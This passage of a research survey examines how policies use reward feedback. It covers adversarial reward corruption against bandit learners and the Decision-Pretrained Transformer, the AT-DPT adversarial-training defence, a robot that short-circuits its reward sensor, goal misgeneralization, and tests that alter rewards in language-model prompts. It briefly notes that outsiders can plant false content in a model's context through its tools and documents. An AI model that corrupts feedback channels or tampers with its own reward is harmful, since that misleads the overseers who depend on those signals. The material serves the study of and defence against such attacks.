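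A better policy may still find the right arm. If that arm's true reward is always 0.8, the attack with $x=1$ makes the observed rewards a mixture of 0.8 and −0.2. Most are still 0.8, so a policy that uses the median instead of the mean still chooses the right arm.

When the only payouts are 0 and 1, there may be no such clue. Suppose the arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the attacker replaces 40 per cent of the better arm's rewards with 0. That arm now shows a 1 with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. In a second task, nobody tampers, and the arms pay 1 with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.6. The shown rewards have the same distribution in both tasks, but the first arm is better only in the task with tampering. The best arm is therefore unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can reveal it.

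A policy that pulls the first arm a fraction $f$ of the time loses $0.2(1-f)$ per pull in the tampered task and $0.12f$ in the honest one. Its worst-case loss is smallest at $f = 0.625$, where it loses 0.075 per pull in either task, however long it plays. If the policy had prior knowledge that no honest arm pays with probability 0.48, it could conclude that someone was tampering.

In general, suppose an attacker can hide the quality of arm $i$, written $p_i$, to within $U_i$ in either direction. Altschuler and colleagues show that a learner can be sure of separating the best arm $i^*$ from arm $i$ only if the effective gap is positive:

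$$(p_{i^*} - U_{i^*}) - (p_i + U_i) > 0.$$

They measure quality by the median. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) applies the same condition to means. With means of 0.8 and 0.6 and the same $U$ for both arms, $U$ must be below 0.1. If an attacker can move 40 per cent of each arm's rewards by $x$ in either direction, $U = 0.4x$. The attacker can therefore make the arms look equal at $x = 0.25$, half the earlier threshold, by lowering the better arm's rewards and raising the other's. Lowering both arms' rewards by the same amount would leave their order unchanged.

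The range of believable rewards limits how far an attacker can shift a mean. If every shown reward must lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false rewards can shift the mean by at most $\varepsilon$. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a salary survey with answers between zero and a million dollars, where 10 per cent of false answers can shift the mean by roughly 100,000 dollars. False rewards usually shift the median much less, but they can still shift it. If an arm's true rewards are spread evenly over an interval of length 2 and 40 per cent of the shown rewards can take any value, the median can be estimated only to within 0.67 on either side, even with unlimited data.

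### Attacking and defending a transformer

Sasnauskas and colleagues tested such attacks on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which predicts the best action from a context of past actions and rewards. The model receives the altered rewards and does not know whether anyone is attacking. The attacker sees the true rewards and tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_h r_h\Big] - \lambda\max\big(0,\|\mu_\phi-\mu_R\|_2-B\big) - \lambda\max\big(0,\|\sigma_\phi\|_2-B_\sigma\big).$$

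The first term is the negative of the model's true return. The second penalizes the attacker if the distance between $\mu_\phi$ and $\mu_R$, the lists of mean false and true rewards for each action, exceeds its budget $B$. The third does the same for the variability of the false rewards. The budget is soft because the attacker can exceed it and take the penalty, whose size is set by $\lambda = 10$.

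The bandits have five arms with true means drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. An episode lasts 500 pulls. The fixed attacker learns one number for each arm and adds it to that arm's reward on the steps it corrupts. With $B=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, it could shift one arm's apparent mean by 1.2, more than the whole range of true means.

The defence, AT-DPT (Adversarially Trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer), starts from an ordinary pretrained model and 200 sampled tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the model plays an episode of each task with corrupted rewards. The attackers then train by REINFORCE to lower the model's true return, and the model trains on the corrupted contexts to predict the truly best action, which an oracle supplies. The process is meant to approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better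 by changing only its own behaviour.

The table shows the regret over 500 pulls when the attacker corrupts 40 per cent of steps. Lower is better, and pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167. The fixed and adaptive attackers were trained against AT-DPT. The adaptive attacker is a transformer that chooses each false reward based on the model's past actions and true rewards. The random attack adds a fixed random offset to each arm's reward, within the same budget.

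| Method | No attack | Random offsets | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 34.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.5 | 34.5 | 104.5 | 90.5 |
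| UCB | 16.0 | 38.2 | 101.3 | 94.3 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 32.0 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Training against fixed attackers cut the loss to a fixed attacker by almost two-thirds and did little harm when there was no attack. But against an adaptive attacker, the model did no better than Thompson sampling or robust UCB. Training against adaptive attackers corrected this weakness, but it raised regret from 13.8 to 21.3 without an attack and from 22.8 to 38.0 against a fixed attacker. Sasnauskas and colleagues call the second increase quite small, although regret rose by two-thirds.

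The conventional robust algorithms helped surprisingly little. Robust UCB estimates each arm's mean after discarding its highest and lowest rewards. When set for 40 per cent corruption, it discards about four-fifths of the data, and its regret without an attack was 15.8, compared with 9.2 when set for 10 per cent. Robust Thompson sampling did worse than the plain version at its recommended settings, so the table shows a tuned version. A model trained to imitate a vulnerable algorithm also inherits much of its weakness. Against the attacker trained on the ordinary transformer, Thompson sampling lost 97.8, and a model trained by Algorithm Distillation to imitate it lost 84.5.

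Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT succeeds because it has learned which tasks are plausible and how the attackers behave. A large false reward can also be easier to recognise than a small one. A budget of 3 spread evenly over five arms changes each reward by about 1.3, more than four times the noise, whereas a budget of 1 changes it by only 0.45. When both training and testing used the smaller budget, AT-DPT had almost no advantage over Thompson sampling, losing 29.3 to the attacker trained against it while Thompson sampling lost 30.1 to its own.

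In another set of bandits, ten actions share a hidden two-number vector that determines their rewards, so a reward for one action is also evidence about the others. With 40 per cent of steps corrupted, the ordinary transformer lost 71.4 against an attacker trained against it, the robust algorithm CRLinUCB lost 35.4 against its own attacker, and AT-DPT lost 2.5. With 20 per cent corrupted, AT-DPT lost 1.4, less than the 3.9 it lost with no attack. This is probably because the attackers' changes depend on which action is best, so the model can learn to use those changes as evidence of the best action.

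### Larger environments

The grid world Darkroom2 has 25 cells and two hidden goals, one worth 1 per step and the other 2. The agent sees only its own position, so it has to find the goals from reward. The attacker may add −1, 0 or 1 to a reward. These are the returns over 200 steps, where higher is better, with each method facing an attacker trained against it on 40 per cent of steps:

| Method | No attack | Attacked |
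|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 267.4 | 242.2 |
| Ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| Natural policy gradient | 241.7 | 228.9 |
| Q-learning | 225.6 | 224.7 |

The attack reduced the ordinary model's return by more than half. Adversarial training prevented most of that loss but lowered the return by 13 per cent when there was no attack. The attack barely affected the two conventional algorithms, but they had trained for 100 episodes on each task before the test, while the transformers began with an empty context.

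One attack from the training run harmed the model's performance by adding 1 to the reward for the goal worth 2. The model received a 3, a value that never occurred in its pretraining, and then stayed in a cell with a low reward. After another round of training, the same attack no longer affected it.

Miniworld is a three-dimensional environment that the agent sees through small images. It contains four coloured boxes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for standing next to the correct one. Without an attack, AT-DPT and the ordinary model earned nearly the same reward, 112.7 and 110.0. Under attack, AT-DPT earned 104.8 and the ordinary model 70.2, with 95 per cent intervals of about 15 points either side. PPO, which also had 100 episodes of practice, earned about 84 when the attacker corrupted 40 per cent of steps. At 10 per cent it earned at least 115, slightly more than AT-DPT, so the defence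 helped mainly when corruption was heavy.

### Limits of the defence

Training AT-DPT requires true rewards for the attackers and an oracle that gives the model the best action, which may not be available outside a simulator. When the oracle named the second-best arm on 30 per cent of steps, regret in the five-armed bandit rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. In Darkroom2, the same share of imperfect demonstrations reduced the return under attack to 178.6, below the ordinary model's 216.1 against the same attackers. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training on recorded episodes with simulated attacks instead, but someone would still have to supply good actions.

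The defence also depends on the assumed attack. In theory, a model at equilibrium should do at least as well against any other attack within the budget as against the one it trained on. But the fixed-trained model lost 39.7 to random offsets within the budget, compared with 22.8 to the trained attacker. That attacker had trained against a copy of the model with a different random seed, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the trained attackers had evidently not found the worst attack available, and Sasnauskas and colleagues do not prove that their procedure reaches an equilibrium.

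A model trained with a budget of 1 was also tested against stronger attackers. It lost 28.5 at a budget of 3 and 34.9 at a budget of 5, but these results may overstate how well it generalises because the strongest attackers had probably not finished training. Thompson sampling lost 94.1 to its own attacker at a budget of 3 and only 65.3 at a budget of 5, although extra budget should not make the best attack weaker. Against random offsets with a budget of 5, the defended model lost 69.8, compared with 54.9 for Thompson sampling and 41.9 for robust UCB.

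None of these attackers could choose which steps to corrupt. An attacker that could save its changes for the most informative rewards, like the malicious attacker described by Altschuler and colleagues, might do more damage with the same number of changes.

### What makes a feedback channel exploitable

An attacker must be able to change the reward input. This is harder when a robot calculates the reward from its own joint sensors than when the reward is a rating from a website or a stranger. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that outsiders can plant false information in a language model's context through the tools and documents it uses. False rewards can also arise by accident. Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A policy with frozen weights could also keep going back to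 the shower if it learned in training to return to wherever its reward was highest.

The damage also depends on how strongly the policy responds to rewards. In the bandit with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a single false reward of 1 multiplies a Bayesian policy's odds on an arm by four. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it multiplies them by nine, so a false reward can shift the policy more when rewards were more reliable in training. Rejecting impossible values would have stopped the false 3 in Darkroom2, but not a false 1 in a bandit whose rewards are 0 or 1. Making the policy less responsive protects it, but also makes true rewards less useful. For example, a language model that gives the same answers when its scores are inverted is safe from false scores because it isn't learning from its scores at all.

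The remaining condition is that nothing else the policy observes can contradict the false reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so if the sensor fails in the shower, no other reading corrects it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other sources, such as a supervisor's description. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives false readings. If the agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, either reading could be false. If each state instead provides reports about the rewards of both, and the reports agree, they must be true, because at least one state's reports are true.

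More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt and more than $2q$ states provide reports about the same state, the majority report gives that state's true reward. A single report from a state known to be safe is also enough. The majority vote works only if most of the reports come from states that are not corrupt, so extra reports don't help if one attacker controls them all.

In the earlier lamp example, the lamp is a second source of information, and the reward-led policy is exploitable only because it ignores the lamp. The bandit has no lamp, so its second source must be another measurement of reward. In the two tasks that no learner could tell apart, the first arm's true reward probability is 0.8 in one and 0.48 in the other. Observing the rewards from thirty pulls of that arm through a channel the attacker could not alter would identify the task about 97 per cent of the time.

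## Policies that see the reward and make little use of it

False rewards do damage when a policy acts on them. A policy fails in the opposite way when it receives true rewards on time but hardly responds to them because it relies on another cue instead.

### Following the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that moves around a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that changes between episodes and that it does not know at the start. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one, and it observes its past rewards. In training, a scripted bot often accompanied it. The bot always visited the spheres in the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember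 the order and carry on alone after the bot disappeared. Following the bot earned no reward in itself, although training also required the agent to predict the bot's position.

Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next and never disappeared. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to another and kept collecting negative reward, finishing with a return well below zero. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have finished with 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. The agent did so badly with the anti-expert because its skills were intact and it used them to follow a bot that went to the wrong spheres.

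Following the partner was a shortcut in the sense used earlier, but here the agent neglected reward, the cue that would still have worked. The partner was never wrong during training, so the agent had no reason to check the reward. A policy that left a bad partner after a penalty would have earned no more than one that followed blindly. In Bayesian terms, a misleading partner had a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

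Training may even have taught the agent the wrong response to a penalty. If it touched a wrong sphere while the expert was present, the mistake was its own, and the best correction was to go back to following the expert. The expert was also an easier source of information than the reward. Five spheres can be visited in 120 orders, and the agent could learn the right one from the expert without being penalized, whereas it had to make a mistake to learn from a negative reward.

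Shah and colleagues found that the agent kept following its partner despite a run of penalties, but this does not show that it ignored reward altogether. It may have learned to use reward when it had no partner from the start, because reward was then its only evidence about the order. The researchers did not test whether changing only the reward input would change the agent's actions.

The group that trained the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow. Shah and colleagues tested a similar remedy in the video game CoinRun. The coin is normally at the end of the level, so agents learn to run to the end instead of to the coin. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to produce agents that found coins anywhere.

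### Changing the rewards in a prompt

Researchers disagree about whether language models neglect reward in the same way. Three groups put a model's earlier attempts and their rewards in its prompt, then changed the rewards. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the reward is crucial. It reports that models barely improved on their zero-shot accuracy (their accuracy with no earlier attempts in the prompt) when rewards were removed or inverted, but that inverting 10 per cent of rewards did little harm. Song and colleagues also found lower performance when they set all rewards to 0. But *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that models improved about as much with inverted, random or missing rewards as with true ones.

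| | Monea and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort a new text into one of 77 or 150 categories | Retry the same puzzle, writing task or science experiment | Retry the same programming problem or science experiment |
| Models in the reward tests | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B, plus five others on programming |
| Form of the reward | A sentence stating whether the answer was right | A number | A number |
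| Measure | Accuracy on 500 held-out texts | Best score so far | Score of each new attempt |

Monea and colleagues also ran their method, without these changes to the rewards, on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and on a small Gemini model. They filled the prompt with either all earlier attempts that fitted or a random tenth of them, redrawn for each new text. The table gives Llama's accuracy, in per cent, on Banking77 (questions from bank customers) and CLINC150 (requests to a digital assistant) after 10,000 texts.

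| Rewards in the prompt | Banking77, all attempts | Banking77, random tenth | CLINC150, all attempts | CLINC150, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, before any attempts | 15–16 | 17.2 | 9.2 | 24.6 |
| None | 3.4 | 30.8 | 5.6 | 38.8 |
| All inverted | 9.8 | 28.2 | 9.8 | 44.8 |
| 10 per cent inverted | 17.4 | 39.4 | 14.6 | 58.6 |
| All true | 18.4 | 45.8 | 17.0 | 58.2 |
| True, with wrong answers left out | 64.8 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

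"Negligible gains" fits the prompts with all attempts, though even true rewards helped little there, but it does not fit the random-tenth prompts. On those, accuracy still rose by about 14 points on both datasets without any rewards, and by 11 and 20 points with every reward inverted. True rewards raised it by 29 and 34 points, so about 40 to 60 per cent of the improvement remained when the rewards were missing or inverted.

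Llama was nonetheless using the rewards. Compared with true rewards, inverted rewards lowered its score by 17.6 points on Banking77 and 13.4 on CLINC150, far more than the sampling error of about 2 points on 500 texts. Inverting a tenth of the rewards lowered the score by 6.4 points on Banking77 and did not lower it on CLINC150.

### How little reward mattered on coding problems

Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B 40 problems from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain programming problems, and the reward is the share of unit tests the program passes. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, and its own score serves as the reward. The model tried each programming problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times, with its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. It clearly outperformed the same model without earlier attempts. Replacing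 the rewards with random ones, or leaving them out, made no reliable difference. Flipping them, so that the best attempt appeared with the worst reward, slightly lowered the scores on the two programming benchmarks, but they stayed well above the scores of the model without earlier attempts.

These results do not rule out a moderate benefit from true rewards. On HumanEval+, the final score was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with none, with a 95 per cent interval of −5.6 to 13.0. Kwon and colleagues accept that this does not prove the effect is zero.

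In that experiment, each condition produced its own attempts, so the prompts differed in more than the rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran another with a fixed set of five attempts per problem, the same in every condition. They used 30 problems from each programming benchmark and six models. Three were open models (Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters), and three were commercial (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). If $S$ is the average score on a problem, they call the result reward-sensitive when

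$$S_{\text{true}} > S_{\text{random}}, \qquad S_{\text{true}} > S_{\text{flipped}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{\text{true}} > S_{\text{no attempts}}.$$

Each of the 360 pairs of a model and a problem is classed as reward-agnostic if the true rewards beat the prompt without attempts but do not beat both of the other prompts.

| Benchmark | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
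| HumanEval+ | 101 | 73 | 6 |
| MBPP+ | 112 | 60 | 8 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

No model had more than two reward-sensitive problems on either benchmark. But a problem counts as reward-agnostic when true rewards tie with random or flipped rewards, and ties seem to have been common. If rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would give the highest score of the three conditions about a third of the time by chance, making roughly 49 of the 147 improved pairs reward-sensitive. The actual number was 14, so unless true rewards do harm, many of the other pairs must have been ties, as happens when the model passes every test in all three conditions.

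Such a tie shows that the model could improve on that problem without true rewards, but not whether the model would have used them on a problem where it still had room to improve. The true rewards also could not help on any problem where all five attempts had scored the same.

In the experiment where attempts accumulated, however, half of the improved MBPP+ problems were reward-sensitive under the same classification, the highest share of the three benchmarks. Chance alone would produce about a third, so this isn't strong evidence that reward mattered, but it suggests that the figure of 14 in 360 understates how often reward helps.

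### Copying earlier attempts

In the spheres task, the agent had a partner to copy. A language model has its own earlier attempts, and Kwon and colleagues measured how strongly the mere presence of an attempt makes Qwen-3.5-9B produce it again. For an attempt $\tau$ at problem $q$, in a prompt containing a set $M$ of ten attempts, they calculated

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\}),$$

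averaged over the tokens (word fragments) of the attempt. A positive value means that including the attempt makes the model more likely to repeat it. With no rewards shown, $\Delta$ was 0.416 for the worst of the ten attempts and 0.162 for the best, so the model had no tendency to favour good attempts.

Adding rewards moved these values only slightly in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. The largest change from the version without rewards was 0.058, about 14 per cent of 0.416. That comparison somewhat understates the effect of reward, because the difference between labelling the worst attempt truthfully and labelling it as the best was 0.114, or 27 per cent of 0.416.

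Kwon and colleagues also generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten attempts.

| Prompt | Programs that repeat one of the ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Attempts with every reward set to 0 | about 27% |
| True rewards and an instruction not to imitate repeated failures | about 30% |

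Even when the prompt showed every attempt as a complete failure, the model repeated the attempts far more often than it would have produced them without seeing them. The order of the attempts mattered more than their rewards. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. Flipping its reward lowered that rate from 3.0 to 1.6 per cent, although the paper's appendix gives 2.4 per cent for the same condition.

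On MBPP+, corrupting the attempts in the prompt barely changed the model's score. It scored 0.245 with intact attempts from an earlier run, and between 0.242 and 0.251 after Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines, spliced in lines from other programs or inserted a random token that broke the code. With attempts at a different problem, the score fell to 0.122. They conclude that attempts help by being relevant to the task, but their ScienceWorld results support this less well, since the model scored −42.2 with its own earlier attempts and −43.0 with attempts at another task.

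They compare this with an earlier finding about in-context learning, in which a model learns from worked examples in its prompt and does nearly as well when the examples have random labels. On this view, the reward plays the same role as those labels.

### Filtering out failed attempts

Monea and colleagues got their best results by leaving wrong answers out of the prompt. This raised Llama's accuracy with the random-tenth prompts from 45.8 to 66.0 per cent on Banking77 and from 58.2 to 81.4 per cent on CLINC150. The prompt then contains only correct answers, much like ordinary worked examples, and the model does not need to interpret the rewards because the surrounding software has already used them to filter out the wrong answers. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that prompts made from the highest-scoring attempts worked better than those made from the lowest-scoring ones on both programming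 benchmarks.

A system can therefore depend heavily on reward even if the model inside it does not. If someone inverted the rewards before they reached the filter, the prompt would fill with wrong answers marked as right. Monea and colleagues inverted rewards only in prompts that kept both right and wrong answers, so their figures do not measure this risk.

Filtering explains their large improvements, but it can't explain why they disagree with Kwon and colleagues about removing or inverting rewards, because both groups left the failed attempts in the prompt for those tests.

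### What the model already knows

Some tasks leave the model less able to judge its own answers, which better explains part of the disagreement. Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with random numbers. Llama started at 24.6 per cent on CLINC150 with the real names, so about a quarter of its unmarked answers would already have been good examples, but it started below 1 per cent with the numbers. With the numbers in place, accuracy did not improve when they withheld the rewards. When they supplied rewards and kept only the right answers, it rose from 0.8 to 27.6 per cent on CLINC150 and from 2.0 to 45.4 per cent on Banking77.

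The meaningless labels make the task resemble a bandit problem, where the model can learn the right choice only from reward. In programming, by contrast, the problem statement gives the model enough information to judge a program by reading it. Kwon and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to tasks where the reward conflicts with the model's existing preferences.

Song and colleagues tried to limit the role of prior knowledge by asking a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. The reward measured overlap with the real abstract, whose wording the model could not have memorised. With their method, scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while Best-of-N and Reflexion levelled off early. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of many independent attempts, and Reflexion has the model write comments on its failures. Both can also use the reward, so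 the comparison favours Song and colleagues' way of using it but does not show how the model would have done without it.

Prior knowledge does not fully explain GPT-4.1's results in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each step of its own answers from 0 (impossible) to 3 (sure), and they added those scores to its next prompt. After 50 attempts, it had solved 90 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 49 per cent for Best-of-N, even though Best-of-N used the true reward to choose its answers. GPT-4.1 could in principle have worked out everything in the scores itself, but they recorded the result of a check that it might not have made while writing its next answer.

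### Different tests of the same task

Differences between tasks cannot fully explain the difference in results, since Song and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues both used ScienceWorld. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, while Kwon and colleagues tested Qwen-3.5-9B and then Llama-3.1-8B. The larger commercial model may make better use of scores.

The two groups also changed the rewards differently. Song and colleagues set them all to 0, which, as with the control policies, is not the same as leaving them out. In the Game of 24, a 0 means that a step is hopeless, and in their writing task it is not a possible score, because scores run from 1 to 10. They also ran a version with no rewards, but it only asked the model for answers unlike its earlier ones, whereas the full method also asked it to build on its best answers. This version's lower performance could be due to the different instructions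 as much as to the missing rewards.

Their measure was the best score so far, which depends on variety as well as quality. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each puzzle on each of ten independent attempts, its average score is 20 per cent, but it will solve about 89 per cent of the puzzles at least once. A model that solves a fifth of the puzzles and repeats the same answer to each one also averages 20 per cent, but its best score stays at 20 per cent. If removing rewards makes a model repeat itself, its best score so far will fall even when its typical attempt is no worse. Kwon and colleagues measured the score of each new attempt, which would not reflect that change.

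Whether the reward is given in words or numbers may also matter. Monea and colleagues used sentences, while Kwon and colleagues mostly used numbers. Flipping the numerical ScienceWorld scores did not lower performance, but when Kwon and colleagues replaced the scores with four descriptions ranging from "failure" to "success", flipping the descriptions did lower it. This result is closer to that of Monea and colleagues.

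Reasoning before answering might also help. Monea and colleagues suspect that models can learn from their mistakes only if they reason about them explicitly. When Kwon and colleagues asked Qwen-3.5-9B to write a short thought first, it repeated its best attempt in 5.7 per cent of programs and its worst in 1.3 per cent, compared with 3.0 and 2.5 per cent without the thought. However, the model may have used the thought to read the code rather than the rewards. The GPT-5 models, which reasoned before every answer, still had almost no reward-sensitive problems. The open models in that study had at most 9 billion parameters, and Kwon and colleagues did not test models above 100 billion.

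A model can also register a reward without acting on it. Song and colleagues examined 2,048 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier text to draw on, in Qwen3-32B. In 597 of them (29 per cent), the attention paid to an earlier response was correlated with its reward, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successful responses and others to failed ones. But a response with a high reward is usually also better written, so the correlation alone does not show that these heads were tracking the reward itself. It also does not show how much they affected the next answer.

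### Reward in maze transformers

By contrast, transformers trained from scratch to adapt to rewards can rely on the rewards they see. The small transformer in *From Memories to Maps* receives a record of another agent's exploration of a maze and must then head for the reward from a new starting point. In a grid of 25 cells, it came close to the maximum return once the record contained a single reward. The reward's location changed from task to task, so the model needed that observed reward to determine where to go.

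Setting the recorded rewards to 0 hardly changed how well the similarities between the model's representations of the grid cells matched the grid's real layout. The model can learn the layout from the recorded movements alone and needs the reward only to locate the goal, so this result does not show that it ignored reward. Further analysis suggests that, after locating the goal, the model works out the direction from its current cell to the goal and moves that way.

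The same change had a larger effect on the model's representations in tree-shaped mazes. There the model appears to mark the steps in its record that lie on the path between the root and the reward. If its current location is on that path, it follows the marks. Otherwise, it moves back towards the root. Reward therefore influences how the model represents the maze as well as the goal.

The tree mazes also show how measuring accuracy by location can hide the importance of reward. The test maze has 127 locations. At six of them the best action is to move further out along a branch, at the goal it is to stay, and at the other 120 it is to move towards the root. A policy that ignored reward and always moved towards the root would therefore choose correctly at 94 per cent of locations but never reach a goal at the end of a branch.

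## Using feedback in training but not in deployment

A designer who expects feedback to be missing or unreliable after training can leave it out of the policy's input, so that it affects the policy only during training. One way to do this is distillation, in which a teacher receives the feedback and a student learns to imitate the teacher without receiving it. Byrd and colleagues' camera-driven racing policy learned this way from an expert that used reward to steer.

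### A teacher with more information than its student

With language models, the teacher and the student can be copies of one network with different prompts. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, write many such methods as a single objective. Let $x$ be a question, $c$ the extra information that only the teacher receives, and $\bar{y}$ a response made of tokens. At position $t$, both copies read the same tokens so far, and each gives a probability distribution for the next one:

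$$q_t = \pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x, c, \bar{y}_{<t}), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \bar{y}_{<t}).$$

Training reduces the average difference between the teacher's distribution $q_t$ and the student's distribution $p_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\bar{y}}\left[\frac{1}{|\bar{y}|}\sum_{t} d(q_t, p_t)\right].$$

The difference $d$ is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. Training on $d$ updates only the student's weights $\theta$.

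One of Zuin and colleagues' tasks rotates the compass a quarter-turn clockwise without mentioning it in the question. Vito is at (−2, 3), and Galen is one cell down from him. Normally Galen would be at (−2, 2), but on the rotated compass "down" means left, so the right answer is (−3, 3). The teacher's prompt includes the worked solution. Suppose the response has reached the first number, and only −3 and −2 are possible. The teacher gives −3 a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.1. The divergence is

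$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

Training raises the student's probability for −3, and the divergence reaches 0 when that probability is 0.9. After training on enough questions, the student can answer new ones without a solution in its prompt, because the same rotation applies to every question.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each question uses the rotated compass, and only $c$ reveals the result. The student cannot match the teacher in both cases. With the divergence above, its best distribution is the average of the teacher's:

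$$p(\cdot \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[q(\cdot \mid x, c)\right].$$

If the teacher is equally confident in both cases, the student gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The same thing happens in the earlier bandit, whose arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the teacher knows the good arm, its student would pull each arm half the time and average 0.50. If the student also received the previous action and trained on the teacher's episodes, it could learn to repeat the last arm, which is the copycat problem again. It would still average 0.50, because its first pull would be a guess.

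In the lamp example, by contrast, the student could match the teacher perfectly by looking at the lamp. Distillation can therefore replace feedback when the student's other inputs contain the same information, or when the information is the same for every task and the weights can store it.

### Turning critiques into better first attempts

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The smaller model answers a prompt $x_0$ with a first attempt $y_0$. The larger model writes a critique $c_0$, and the smaller one makes a second attempt $y_1$ with the critique in its prompt. There is no critique in deployment, so only the quality of the first attempt matters.

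Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning maximises the total reward of both attempts. This can teach the model to revise well, but the objective does not use the content of the critique to improve the first attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues propose two ways to do that.

Their self-distillation method treats a second attempt as if the model had given it straight away. Its update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(x_0,y_1)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\right],$$

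where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts at the same prompt. A corrected answer that beats this average becomes more likely as a first answer. The choice of $b$ matters. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and the critiques lead to eight correct second attempts. Subtracting the second attempts' own average would leave 0 for every answer, so the model would learn nothing just when the critiques worked best. Subtracting the first attempts' average leaves 0.75.

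Strictly, the update should also correct for the second attempts having come from a different prompt. This correction multiplies the probability ratios of every token, and in long answers the product varies so much that training becomes unstable. Song, Chen and colleagues got better results by leaving it out and accepting some bias.

Their second method, feedback modelling, keeps the ordinary multi-turn objective and adds a loss for predicting the critiques:

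$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h -\log p_\theta(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\right].$$

The model learns to predict what the critic would write about an answer. A failed attempt may earn no reward, but its critique still contains information about what went wrong.

The table gives scores for first attempts without critiques. Puzzle and maths scores are percentages, and writing scores run from 1 to 10. The names in brackets are the training sets. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

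| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
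| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

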